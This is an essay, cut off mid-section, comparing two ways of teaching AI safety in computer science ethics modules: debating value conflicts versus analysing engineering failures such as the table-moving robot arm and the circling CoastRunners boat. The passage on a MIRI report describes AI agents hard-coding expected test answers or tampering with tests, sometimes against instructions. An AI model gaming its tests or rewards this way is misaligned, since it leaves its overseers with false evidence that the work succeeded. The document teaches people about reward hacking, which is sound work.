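# Value conflicts and engineering failures: two ways of teaching AI safety in computer science ethics modules

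## What are the two ways of presenting an AI problem to students?

An embedded ethics module is one or two class meetings on ethics, usually with an assignment, inside an ordinary computer science course. Harvard, MIT, Stanford and the University of Toronto run such modules, and the teacher is often a philosopher. A module is philosophy-led if someone trained in philosophy designs and mainly teaches it. *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works at Harvard. An advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy consults the computer scientist in charge, picks an ethical issue connected with the course, leads the meetings and designs the assignment, which may be a short essay defending a position. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) describes modules at Northeastern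 University, where each meeting lasted an hour and forty minutes. Students in the introductory AI course then spent about an hour on a written analysis of one application, such as an autonomous weapon or a domestic robot. They listed the people it would affect, the points where those people's values might conflict, and the worst that could follow from widespread use. They handed this in with the next week's problem set, and the course's regular teaching assistants graded it against a rubric that the philosopher had written.

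A teacher with an hour or two for an AI problem can present it in two ways. One is to present a conflict between values and ask students to reason their way to a position. The other is to present a system that does not do what its designers intended and ask students to find out why. The difference in the work students have to do is easiest to see in two small cases.

### The robot that moved the table

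In 2018 OpenAI released a set of simulated robotics tasks for researchers to practise on. In one, a simulated Fetch, an existing robotic arm, has to push a block to a target position on a table. A program learns to control the arm by trying movements and receiving a score, without anyone programming the movements themselves. Training adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This is reinforcement learning, and the rule that produces the score is the reward function.

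The block task used a very simple rule, described in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the technical report on these tasks: the program received 0 while the block was within five centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise. To get the highest possible total, a program therefore had to move the block to the target at once and keep it there.

Someone who trained an arm on this task found that it had learned to move the table. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a list of such incidents that researchers at the AI company DeepMind helped to compile, describes the case in only one sentence and credits a 2018 bug report by a user named Chopra, but the likely mechanism is easy to reconstruct. If the target is a fixed point in space rather than a mark on the table top, the arm can bring the block closer to it by shoving the table, just as it could by pushing the block. The reward function contains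 only a distance and a tolerance, with no term for moving the table. The training method, hindsight experience replay, may also have helped. It reuses failed attempts by treating the place where the block ended up as the target, so an accidental bump of the table could have taught the arm that bumping the table moves the block.

The designers wanted an arm that could push objects around a table, but what they could easily measure was a distance. A proxy objective is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people actually want. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy objective through behaviour that defeats its purpose. Many researchers call this specification gaming. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the right answers and a good mark without learning anything.

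*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) also restates a formal version from Skalse and colleagues. It compares a proxy reward function with the true one, which scores what the designers want. The proxy is "unhackable" if a change of behaviour that raises the expected proxy score can never lower the expected true score. The distance rule fails this condition. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one arm pushes the block properly and gets it to the target in seven attempts out of ten, while another shoves the table and gets it there in nine. The distance rule favours the second arm. If only proper pushes count towards the true score, the second arm's true score is zero, so switching from the first arm to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true score.

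Current AI systems show the same pattern as the simulated arm. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers train these systems on user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, and on passing automated tests as a proxy for working code. According to the full MIRI report, current AI agents often write the expected test answers directly into a program instead of solving the problem, or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being told not to. The table-moving arm is still the better classroom example because it is simple enough for a student to understand as a whole.

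Reward hacking is one of the problems of alignment, the task of getting an AI system to do what it should. *The AI Alignment Problem*, a set of slides by Caldwell, Kwak and Rivera for Stanford's introductory AI course, also uses the block-and-table robot. It follows the philosopher Iason Gabriel in separating four meanings of "should": the system might do what a person instructs, what they intend, what they would want if they were rational and well informed, or what it morally ought to do. If the reward function counts as the instruction, the robot arm did what its designers instructed but not what they intended. The example does not address whether pushing blocks was in anyone's interest or morally right.

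### The patient records

In the second case, a research group wants a hospital's records of several hundred thousand patients to learn which early symptoms precede a particular cancer. The hospital can remove the names, but a birth date, a postcode and a rare diagnosis may be enough to identify someone. It can blur those details too, but the researchers may need the dates and places to find the pattern. Asking every patient for consent would respect the patients more, but would probably leave a smaller sample, biased towards people who reply to such requests.

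This is a value conflict, in which pursuing one good means giving up some of another. The hospital is an illustration, but real modules cover the same subject. Grosz and colleagues describe a Harvard module, part of the basic undergraduate course on data systems, that examined why privacy is valuable, whether it is a right, and how it trades off against other social goods such as healthcare. A companion module for graduate students covered why consent notices and anonymisation fail to protect some flows of information.

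The hospital's software is working correctly, and the database returns the right records to the people with permission to see them. Better engineering could reduce the conflict, for instance by blurring records in a way that loses less medical detail, and a good student should think of that. But as long as some detail is lost, somebody has to decide how much privacy to give up for how much medical benefit, and they can't find the answer by inspecting the code.

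### The tradeoff framing and the failure framing

In the patient records case, the teacher asks, "Which should we choose, and why?" A student has to take a position, perhaps that the hospital should release coarse data to vetted researchers and let patients opt out, and support it with reasons that someone who disagrees could weigh. Two students can defend opposite policies and both do well. Grosz and colleagues found that computer science students, who were used to problem sets with a single correct answer, often had trouble when an ethical problem had several acceptable answers.

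The question about the robot is "why did it do that, and how do we stop it?" The class doesn't need to debate whether moving the table was acceptable, since everyone agrees that the designers didn't want it. Students instead have to give an explanation that could turn out to be false. One possible explanation is that the score depended only on the block's position and the simulated table was free to slide. That suggests at least two repairs: fixing the table to the floor, or measuring the block's position relative to the table top. Either might fail because the arm could find another shortcut, and the only way to find out is to train it again and watch what it does.

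In the tradeoff framing, the teacher presents an AI problem as a value conflict for students to settle by moral reasoning. In the failure framing, the teacher presents it as a system not doing what its designers meant. Students then carry out a failure analysis, in which they state that intent, find what the objective actually rewards, locate the fault, repair it and test the repair.

Writers on alignment routinely use the language of failure. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, classes specification gaming as a "failure mode". Krakovna and colleagues trace it to a misspecified task and say explicitly that the learning algorithm is not at fault. They add that a table-moving arm would be good news to a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can find high-scoring behaviour, because the algorithm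 found some. The behaviour becomes a failure once someone compares it with what was intended. So a teacher who uses the failure framing has usually already decided what the system is for, and the lesson can skip the question of whether it ought to be for that without anyone noticing.

The tradeoff framing can also lead students to overlook engineering failures. A class that debates how the hospital should balance privacy against research tends to assume that the system will carry out whatever balance the class prefers. Suppose the hospital settles on a policy and has engineers train a program to blur the records, scoring it on how few patients a standard test can re-identify. The program might learn to defeat that test while leaving patients exposed to others. In that case, even excellent moral reasoning about the policy would not have made the patients safer.

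Both framings are tendencies in teaching, not official doctrines. The claim that philosophy-led modules lean towards the tradeoff framing rests on a few published module descriptions and their designers' stated aims, and a classroom can differ a good deal from its write-up. Northeastern's designers perhaps come closest to a stated position, since they want students to give up the belief that moral concerns about technology have purely technical solutions. Yet diagnosis takes up much of one of their own sessions. Kopec and colleagues report that small groups in the AI course spent about 45 minutes on examples such as facial recognition and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that scores reports of possible child neglect in one Pennsylvania county. The groups had to trace possible sources of bias in each system and anticipate the harm that might result, which is a good part of failure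 analysis. As the designers describe it, the groups then discussed what they had found, but did not build or test a repair.

Other lessons mix the two more evenly. In the Stanford slides, Caldwell and colleagues first offer three ways to decide which values an AI system should follow: take them from international human rights law, choose them without knowing one's own place in society, or combine many people's views through voting and discussion. A few slides later, they present the robot and two causes of reward hacking, which are badly specified rewards and mistaken assumptions about how a system will interact with its surroundings. In the Harvard Gazette's November 2025 article *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated*, Michael Pope, a postdoctoral fellow who taught a Harvard session on a self-driving car accident, described the case as "a cautionary tale and a challenge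 for improving design."

An older Harvard module, for a course on programming languages, falls almost exactly between the two approaches. According to Grosz and colleagues, the students had already studied techniques for verifying that a program behaves as its design specification requires. The philosopher then introduced *ethical* specifications, which would help keep a program's behaviour morally acceptable. Writing such a specification takes moral judgement, while checking a program against it is engineering. The example of the table-moving arm adds a third task, noticing that a program can meet every stated requirement without achieving what the specification was meant to achieve.

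The two framings can share a lesson, so teachers do not have to choose one permanently. But the failure framing requires skills that an ethics module may have neither the time nor the staff to teach. This raises the questions of whether a philosophy-led module can teach failure analysis and who would need to teach it. Harvard's experience is somewhat encouraging about staffing. Philosophers there worried about their lack of technical expertise, but Grosz and colleagues report that the technical barrier to a productive ethical discussion of computing systems was much lower than many of them expected, although those without a computing background still needed support. That finding, however, concerns ethical discussion. A philosopher with a modest grasp of databases can lead a good argument about patient records, but if a student asks why the arm still moves the table after the repair, the teacher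 or a colleague in the room needs to be able to work out the answer.

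## How do embedded ethics modules teach value conflicts, and what have they been shown to achieve?

Harvard's programme grew out of two elective courses, one on privacy and one on the design of intelligent systems, in which students studied ethics alongside technical methods. The teachers noticed that even students who cared about ethics lost sight of it when given a technical design task. Grosz and colleagues therefore put short modules into many ordinary courses, hoping that students who met ethical questions repeatedly would get into the habit of asking them.

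Many of the questions they had in mind were value conflicts. They write that designers will often have to "negotiate among competing values", such as efficiency against accessibility for a varied group of users, or maximising benefits against avoiding harm. They want students to learn three skills: identifying and anticipating ethical problems in computing, reasoning about them with concepts from moral philosophy, and communicating the result. They also divide the labour between disciplines, with computer scientists contributing knowledge of what people can do with a technology and philosophers contributing skill in evaluating and defending arguments about what people should do with it. Under this division, explaining why a robot arm moved a table is a job for computer scientists, and a philosopher has no particular reason to teach it.

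### How the lessons work

The tradeoff framing is clearest in the University of Toronto's *Contact Tracing*, which describes two one-hour classes for first-year programmers. Students first learn to represent people and their meetings as a graph, a set of points with lines between them, and consider what data a contact-tracing system for a disease such as COVID-19 might record. They then discover that someone could use the system to infer private facts. For instance, someone who met only one person all week and then gets an exposure alert knows who is ill. Next, students take the viewpoints of people with different stakes, such as an overwhelmed acute-care doctor and a chronically ill person in insecure work who fears a leak. The designers say they want students to practise noticing and raising ethical questions, not to hunt for the "right" answer.

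In the follow-up class, students learn that anonymising the data does not solve the privacy problem. Collecting less data protects privacy better, since nobody can leak a location the system never recorded, but it also weakens the protection of public health. Each student then has to justify a design to someone who would have preferred the opposite choice. This is demanding because a student who chose privacy, for example, has to explain to a doctor why some additional infections are acceptable.

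*CS 182 Repository Entry* describes a more general procedure, which Wells wrote for Harvard's undergraduate AI course in 2021. Students applied it to the Allegheny child-neglect tool, asking whom the tool would affect and how it would affect each of them in terms of benefit and harm, respect for their autonomy, and justice. Wells reminded them that these values can conflict, because a system that benefits more people may be less just. The students then looked for improvements a computer scientist could make to the data, design or deployment, and finally asked whether to build such a system at all. Earlier lectures had covered fairness and value alignment, and students had already discussed technical solutions to problems such as discriminatory loan systems and self-driving cars. Wells deliberately did not focus on particular problems of that sort. She set no assignment, and noted afterwards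 that students needed more examples of each kind of impact.

Northeastern's modules on "values analysis" were designed to counter several beliefs that their teachers kept meeting in class. Kopec and colleagues report that many students regard a technology as a mere tool, so that any moral responsibility falls on its users. Others leave moral concerns to a compliance board or assume that the law settles them. Students who hold none of these views often still think that every moral concern has a technical solution, or that some formula will rank the options. Any of these beliefs gives a system's designer a reason to stop thinking about the people it affects.

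In Northeastern's machine-learning course, small groups played *Survival of the Best Fit*, a web game about designing a hiring procedure. The class then checked whether any group had found a procedure that was fair both in its steps and in its results. The module also covered ethical or political reasons for rejecting some "perfectly" predictive models, even though they have no prediction errors for an engineer to fix.

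The strongest reason to teach value conflicts is that designers cannot avoid choosing between values. Someone who builds a contact-tracing app without noticing the conflict between privacy and public health has still settled it, probably by keeping whatever data was easiest to store. Skill at repairing systems helps only after someone has made that choice. Kopec, who now directs Harvard's programme, told the Harvard Gazette that students also learn from these discussions that other people in the room hold different values, and have to defend their own. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's large introductory course, wanted students to think about whether to build something, and to do so long before a manager asks them to build it.

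### A conflict that no debugging removes

Better engineering would remove some of these conflicts. But Harvard's machine-learning module included an "impossibility" result about fairness, which shows that at least one kind will remain unless predictions are perfect. The class discussed the result alongside COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely an offender is to commit another crime and that judges have used in parole hearings. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, published a version of the result in 2017 that needs only school algebra.

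Suppose that a tool flags some people as high risk and leaves the rest alone. Four quantities describe how it treats a group:

- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who will reoffend.
- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of people who will not reoffend but whom the tool flags anyway.

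Chouldechova's identity connects them:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

It follows from the definitions. The tool correctly flags a fraction *p* × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. It makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one, so multiplying these two expressions gives the wrong flags as a fraction of the group. Dividing by 1 − *p*, the fraction who will not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

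In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people have reoffending rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, 80% of the people the tool flags reoffend, and the tool misses 20% of reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 400 | 160 |
| Other people the tool flags | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
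| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

The tool is four times as likely to flag a non-reoffender in group A as one in group B. Yet flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool misses the same proportion of reoffenders in each.

A programmer can equalise the false positive rates, but only by making something else unequal. Cutting group A's rate to 5% while keeping its flags 80% correct would limit the tool to 25 wrong flags and 100 correct ones, so it would miss 400 of the 500 reoffenders. Raising group B's rate to 20% while still catching 160 reoffenders would produce 160 wrong flags, so only half of that group's flags would be correct.

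Better prediction helps people who would otherwise be flagged wrongly. If 95% of flags were correct in both groups, with the same share of missed reoffenders, the false positive rates would fall to about 4.2% and 1.1%, but the ratio between the groups would stay at four to one. As long as the tool catches some reoffenders and the other two measures stay equal across the groups, the false positive rates match only if the base rates match or the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

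So someone has to decide which inequality to accept. The Harvard module gave students two theories of what makes discrimination wrong: treating people differently because of their group (anti-classification), or keeping a disadvantaged group in a lower position (anti-subordination). A programmer would usually have to set a different cut-off for each group to equalise the false positive rates. That would be wrong under an anti-classification theory, but an anti-subordination theory may permit or even require it. Measuring the tool's accuracy further can't settle which theory is right. For their assignment, students designed a hiring algorithm to reduce unequal effects on different groups while producing good outcomes in the labour market, and then defended their design choices.

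Diagnosis still matters here, because the base rates depend on how the data were collected. If the records count arrests, and the police watch group A more closely, the 50% partly measures policing. A class that accepts both base rates may spend its hour debating a conflict that is partly caused by faulty data. Correcting the data would change the size of the gap, but would remove it only if the true base rates are equal.

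The same arithmetic could also apply to the ethical specifications in Harvard's programming-languages module. Suppose a student specified that the risk tool's PPV, FNR and FPR must each be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, every useful but imperfect tool will fail the check, and the failure will not show which requirement to drop. The student has to return to moral argument to choose, then rewrite the specification. Checking can then show whether the program meets the revised specification.

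### What the evaluations measured

Harvard's pilot ran from spring 2017 to spring 2018 in 14 courses, with a short student survey after each session. Grosz and colleagues report that over 80% of students in every course agreed that the session was interesting. In all but two courses, over 80% said they would like to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. These are good ratings, but the published results include no prior survey or comparison class. Grosz and colleagues argue that one module is too small an intervention for a before-and-after survey to be useful. They expect the effect to build up over many courses and want to measure it over years.

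Diane Horton and colleagues at Toronto used a comparison group in a 2022 study of two ethics modules on contact tracing. Their abstract, in the Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's *Publications and Presentations*, reports that students' interest in ethics and their confidence in identifying, raising and discussing ethical issues rose significantly. The figures below are second-hand, from *Notes on "Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses"*, a summary that a reader of the study posted online.

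In winter 2021, 217 students took the modules in weeks 8 and 12 of a second programming course for computer science majors, while 624 students in a different second programming course took none. Both groups answered six questions about their interest and confidence, scored out of 42 in total. The average rose from 28.14 to 32.39 among students who took the modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 in the comparison group. The final gap of about four points is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, a respectable effect for two classes.

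The comparison rules out a general rise in confidence about ethics among all second-term programmers, but not other differences between the courses, because the researchers did not assign students at random. Women made up 38% of the comparison group and 24% of the other group, and the comparison group also had more students who were the first in their families to attend university.

*Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla et al., 2026) summarises a later Toronto study, published by Horton's team in 2023, in which students' scores on this kind of survey dropped between semesters and returned to their earlier level after a new module. Taking several modules in one semester did not raise students' confidence further. Horton's team concluded that a modest number of modules, spaced over a degree, may be enough. Harvard expected the effects of modules to compound, but here a new module seems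 only to have restored what had faded. However, a survey of attitudes may be a poor way to detect the lasting habit Harvard hoped for.

In 2024 the Toronto researchers followed students into industrial and research placements. They looked at whether the modules led students to learn more about ethics on their own and to recognise ethical issues at work, and whether students said the modules had helped them there. The results suggested a positive effect, but the researchers said it needed further assessment.

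Kopec and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses and analysis plan before starting their study at Northeastern in autumn 2021. They surveyed students in five courses before and after the modules, asking them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of 416 students, 189 provided a usable pair of surveys. There was no comparison class. To check for drift, they included a statement that the modules should not have affected, about how sure students had been of their choice of major before they enrolled.

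| Statement, in shortened form | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Technology design is value laden at multiple points | 3.87 | 4.21 |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 |
| Whatever the law permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Designers need experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 |
| Check: I was already sure of my major before enrolling | 3.63 | 3.71 |

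The first three changes were statistically significant, but the fourth was not. The check also changed, by 0.08, and when the researchers compared the statements with it, only those about value-laden design and the law still showed a significant change. The increase on value-laden design is the most convincing result in the table. Students also had more room to improve on that statement, since only about a quarter had given the most favourable answer beforehand, compared with over 60% for the statements about moral implications and outside experts.

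The statement about experts is the most relevant to framing because the researchers used it to measure the belief that moral concerns have purely technical solutions. Responses to it changed by 0.07, slightly less than for the check. Students may have rejected that belief before the modules, or agreeing that experts are useful may be a weak test of it. Either way, the study offers very little evidence that the modules corrected the belief.

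Afterwards, students also agreed, with average ratings between 3.88 and 4.23, that the modules had made them better at noticing ethical implications, more appreciative of the range of ethical concerns, more motivated to address them and better able to find help. They did not agree that the modules had improved their programming (average 2.58), so they were not simply agreeing with every statement. Still, these ratings are students' opinions of their own progress, and the study's authors included the two people who taught the modules.

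Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a more mixed picture, although most of it concerns full courses or general exposure to ethics teaching rather than embedded modules. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 464 American computing students and professionals, which asked whether they had ever completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. Those who had were more confident that they could deal with ethical issues. They also agreed more with what the paper calls techno-solutionism, for example that the right techniques can always correct biases in a dataset. This association was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.17), and a one-time survey cannot show that the courses caused it. People with more faith in technology may also be more confident in general. Still, greater techno-solutionism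 is the opposite of what Northeastern's designers are trying to achieve, so programmes have reason to measure it directly.

Foster-Hanson, Oktar and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Measurement of Technology Ethics Education using the REGAIN Empirical Framework*, came closer to testing whether students notice problems for themselves. They compared 67 students from a semester-long technology ethics course with 315 similar students who had not taken it. Each student read descriptions of four products, such as facial recognition software. Only the last two descriptions stated an ethical concern.

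The ethics students rated the situations as more morally serious than the other group did (5.77 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale). But the researchers report no significant difference in moral awareness for the descriptions with no stated concern, so they do not claim that the course made students better at anticipating harms. Somewhat more encouragingly, the gap between the groups did not differ detectably between the two kinds of description, and the ethics students used more ethical terms in their written answers to both. However, too few students had completed the survey at the start of term for a before-and-after comparison, and students had chosen to take the course.

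Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 students and recent graduates about their job searches. All came from institutions that taught some AI ethics, but most put pay, location and workplace culture ahead of ethical and social issues. One respondent said they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether ethics teaching affected these choices. Students who put pay first may also have understood the ethics lessons but needed the money.

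Abdalla and colleagues point out that most courses judge their ethics teaching by proxy measures, such as students' self-reported satisfaction and awareness. Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), who embedded ethics assignments in three courses, also examined students' confidence and their opinions of ethics teaching. According to *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), whether students carry ethical reasoning into their later technical courses is still an open question for theoretical computer science.

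None of these evaluations tested failure analysis. To test it, researchers would have to give students an unfamiliar system that scores well but behaves badly, and ask them to explain the behaviour, propose a repair and predict what could still go wrong. Measuring students' confidence in raising ethical issues is a poor substitute, because a confident student can still give the wrong explanation. The designers never promised to teach failure analysis, so the missing test does not count against their modules, but their results are not evidence that the modules teach it.

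### A student's complaint

*What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?*, an April 2023 magazine article by the Harvard student Lattman in the student newspaper, the *Harvard Crimson*, describes a module in a programming course with nearly 200 students, of whom about 50 attended. The philosopher spent the first 20 minutes on the meaning of "responsible", then discussed cases such as an Amazon hiring algorithm that discriminated by sex. For the assignment, students had 400 words to say what a software engineer who foresees that a design choice would cause harm should do. Lattman answered that she would not make that choice, as any decent person would say. But she had no idea what tools she could use to foresee the harm, and wrote, "I never learned how to actually prevent the harm."

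Other students had related objections. Alexander Pedersen thought that a module in his machine-learning course had missed the chance to explore how biased data affects a system's predictions. Naomi Bashkansky, a member of Harvard's student AI safety group, said that students often knew the correct answer before the lecture began. A genuine value conflict should not have an answer that everyone can guess, so her criticism concerns how well some lectures presented tradeoffs. Two other students praised the modules. The magazine article quotes only a handful of people, so it is weak evidence of how common any of these views are, and the pilot surveys had been far more favourable.

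A defender of the modules could cite Alison Simmons, who co-founded the programme. She told Lattman that feedback had been extremely positive, that she expected repeated modules to have an effect, and that the real test would be graduates' work in industry. Salil Vadhan, a computer scientist, described a course in which students modelled some of the module's ideas of fairness mathematically in a homework problem. A defender could add that the rest of a computer science degree already teaches students to find and repair faults, so an hour with a philosopher is better spent on what the degree doesn't cover. Some harms also have no technical remedy, since an engineer who has done everything right with the risk tool above still has to decide which people will bear more of its mistakes.

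These replies answer much of the complaint, but they do not fully address foresight. The first of Harvard's own three skills includes anticipating ethical problems, and students cannot anticipate many of them without knowing how systems go wrong. In the Amazon case, the lecturer asked whether the company should have foreseen that its algorithm would discriminate. That is a moral question about negligence, but answering it requires some idea of what the algorithm had learned from and what ordinary testing would have revealed. Lattman wrote that she did not feel she had the technical expertise to answer.

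## What must students understand to explain why an AI system gamed its objective?

Part of the expertise that Lattman missed is a procedure that students can practise on a small example. Written out in full, failure analysis takes seven steps:

1. State the behaviour that the designers want.
2. Write down the reward exactly as the system receives it.
3. Work out which behaviour scores highest.
4. Compare that behaviour with the intended one.
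5. Locate the fault. It may lie in the reward function, in a reward model that someone trained on human judgements, in the environment, or in conditions that changed after training.
6. Repair it.
7. Test the repair under stronger optimisation, such as a longer run, more training or a more capable system.

### The boat that went in circles

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI were training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) explains that the team used the game's score as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing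 and steered the boat in a wide circle, timed to hit each target as it came back. The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

In an invented version of the game, a run lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the program chooses how to steer at each step. Circling earns 0.3 points a step. Finishing the course takes 200 steps and earns 60 points from targets along the way, plus a bonus of 100 for crossing the finish line, which ends the run.

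The designers want the boat to finish quickly, and the reward consists of the numbers just given. A boat that circles for the whole run earns 0.3 × 1,000 = 300 points, while a boat that goes straight to the finish earns 60 + 100 = 160. The intended behaviour therefore earns 140 points less than circling, which explains why the program circles. A student who writes that the program "cheated" has described the behaviour without explaining it.

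A designer who compared only the points earned per step could easily miss this problem. Racing to the finish earns 0.8 points a step, more than twice the rate for circling, but the racing boat stops earning after 200 steps while the circling boat keeps earning.

### Locating the fault

The boat can score points by hitting the same three targets again and again, although the designers cared only about reaching the finish. In an article for Google DeepMind (2020), Krakovna and colleagues classify these points as a shaping reward, which gives a program something to learn from before it reaches its goal. Shaping rewards make some tasks easier to learn, but they can also change which behaviour scores highest.

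A failure can also come from a fault in the training environment rather than the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the researchers working on them. It separates systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their training environment. In one of its illustrations, a cleaning robot is rewarded for minimising visible clutter, so it might hide things in the wrong cabinets. The fault there is in the reward. If a program exploits a bug in a simulator, however, the environment is faulty, and a new reward function may leave the bug in place. The table-moving arm could count as either kind of failure, since one possible repair changes the table and the other changes the reward.

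Sometimes the reward and the environment are both sound, but conditions change after training. A boat that learned to race properly on one course might run aground on another. Rewriting its reward would not help, though training it on more courses might. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) offers a way to tell this kind of failure from a bad reward. It describes small test environments, some of which have both a reward that the program receives and a performance measure hidden from it. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden measure, which points to a faulty reward. In other environments, built to test robustness, the algorithms struggled to earn the reward itself. Students can apply the same test to any failure by checking whether the system earned a high reward despite doing the intended task badly, or earned a low reward as well.

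### Repairing the reward, and breaking it again

The obvious fix for the boat is to increase the bonus for finishing. Going straight to the finish earns 60 points plus the bonus, and circling endlessly earns 300, so any bonus above 240 should be enough. With a bonus of 250, for example, going straight to the finish earns 310 points.

If the run lasts 2,000 steps, circling earns 600 and racing still earns 310, so the boat goes back to the lagoon. The bonus worked only for one run length, and nobody would have noticed without trying another.

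A careful student will find a worse problem even in the shorter run. The comparison so far left out a boat that circles for 800 steps and then finishes in the last 200. It earns 240 points in the lagoon and 310 for finishing, or 550 in total. Raising the bonus can't fix this, because the late finisher collects it too. Even under the original bonus of 100, the late finisher would have beaten endless circling by 400 points to 300, so endless circling was never the best available behaviour, just the better of the two considered. Training might not find the late finish, because the program would have to discover that leaving the lagoon at the right moment scores more points.

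Charging for time works better. Suppose the designers restore the bonus of 100 and deduct 0.4 points for every step:

| Behaviour over 1,000 steps | Original reward | Bonus raised to 250 | Bonus of 100, minus 0.4 a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish at once | 160 | 310 | 80 |
| Circle for 800 steps, then finish | 400 | 550 | 0 |
| Circle throughout | 300 | 300 | −100 |

Finishing at once now scores highest, and circling loses more points the longer the run lasts. But a program that trained for longer might learn a tighter circle worth 0.5 points a step. Circling would then gain 0.1 points a step after the penalty, and a program that circled before finishing would score 160 points, compared with 80 for one that finished at once.

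Krakovna and colleagues mention a kind of shaping reward, called potential-based, that avoids this trap. In the boat game, the designers would give points for ground gained along the course and take away the same number for ground lost. A boat that circles the lagoon ends up where it began, so it earns nothing overall. Deducting a few points for time would then make an early finish better than a late one. This reasoning covers every possible route, provided that the game works as described. If a bug let the boat slip through a barrier and cross the line early, nobody could find it from the arithmetic, and someone would have to train the boat and watch what it did.

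### Why a safe proxy is hard to find

Choosing a safe proxy at the start sounds easier than repairing a bad one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated when a safe proxy exists. They call a system's rule for choosing actions its policy, written π. The return of a policy, *J*(π), is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards usually counting for less. In these terms, a proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

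*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

Under the boat's original reward, going from racing (π) to circling (π′) meets both conditions: the proxy return rises and the true return falls.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at one point. If the robot earns points only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner prefers two clean rooms to one. If the robot earns points for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because no plan that scores higher on it leaves fewer rooms clean.

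That holds only while the robot follows fixed plans. Suppose it can also clean a room on some days and not on others. One policy cleans the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days, which averages 0.5 points on the proxy and 1.5 on the owner's true reward. Another cleans only the attic, on 60% of days, and averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy is hackable once these policies are allowed.

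Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens very generally. If a system may follow any policy, including policies that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training, or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract mentions only the constant case, but the theorem allows both.) The same is true if we consider only policies that score almost as well as possible. But when the system chooses from a finite list of policies, as the robot does with its fixed plans, there are always unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, as long as the list contains some real variety.

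The result is less alarming than it may sound, because a hackable proxy is one that a system *could* game, and Skalse and colleagues say that hacking may never occur. Their definition also counts pairs of policies that training would almost certainly never visit. They note that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes, yet a dishwashing reward that fails to credit solving climate change counts as hackable.

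Later researchers therefore looked for a definition closer to practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A proxy is good if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, as average traffic speed does with shorter commutes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. Students can test for this by measuring whether the optimised system does worse than the base policy.

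### When people train the reward

Clark and Amodei mostly suggested ways to train the boat without writing a reward by hand. The program could imitate human racers, or learn from human feedback on its runs. It could also train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They warned that this last approach could go wrong, because a program that has played many games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat driving off a real road as minor.

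Human feedback became a common way to train chatbots. Developers collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on the reward model. The reward model is still a proxy, and a system can learn to hack it too. Deng and Rivera make this point to Stanford students in *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, a lecture that begins with the boat example.

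In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how optimising a proxy reward goes wrong as the optimisation gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of the human judge to supply the "true" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and used those as proxies.

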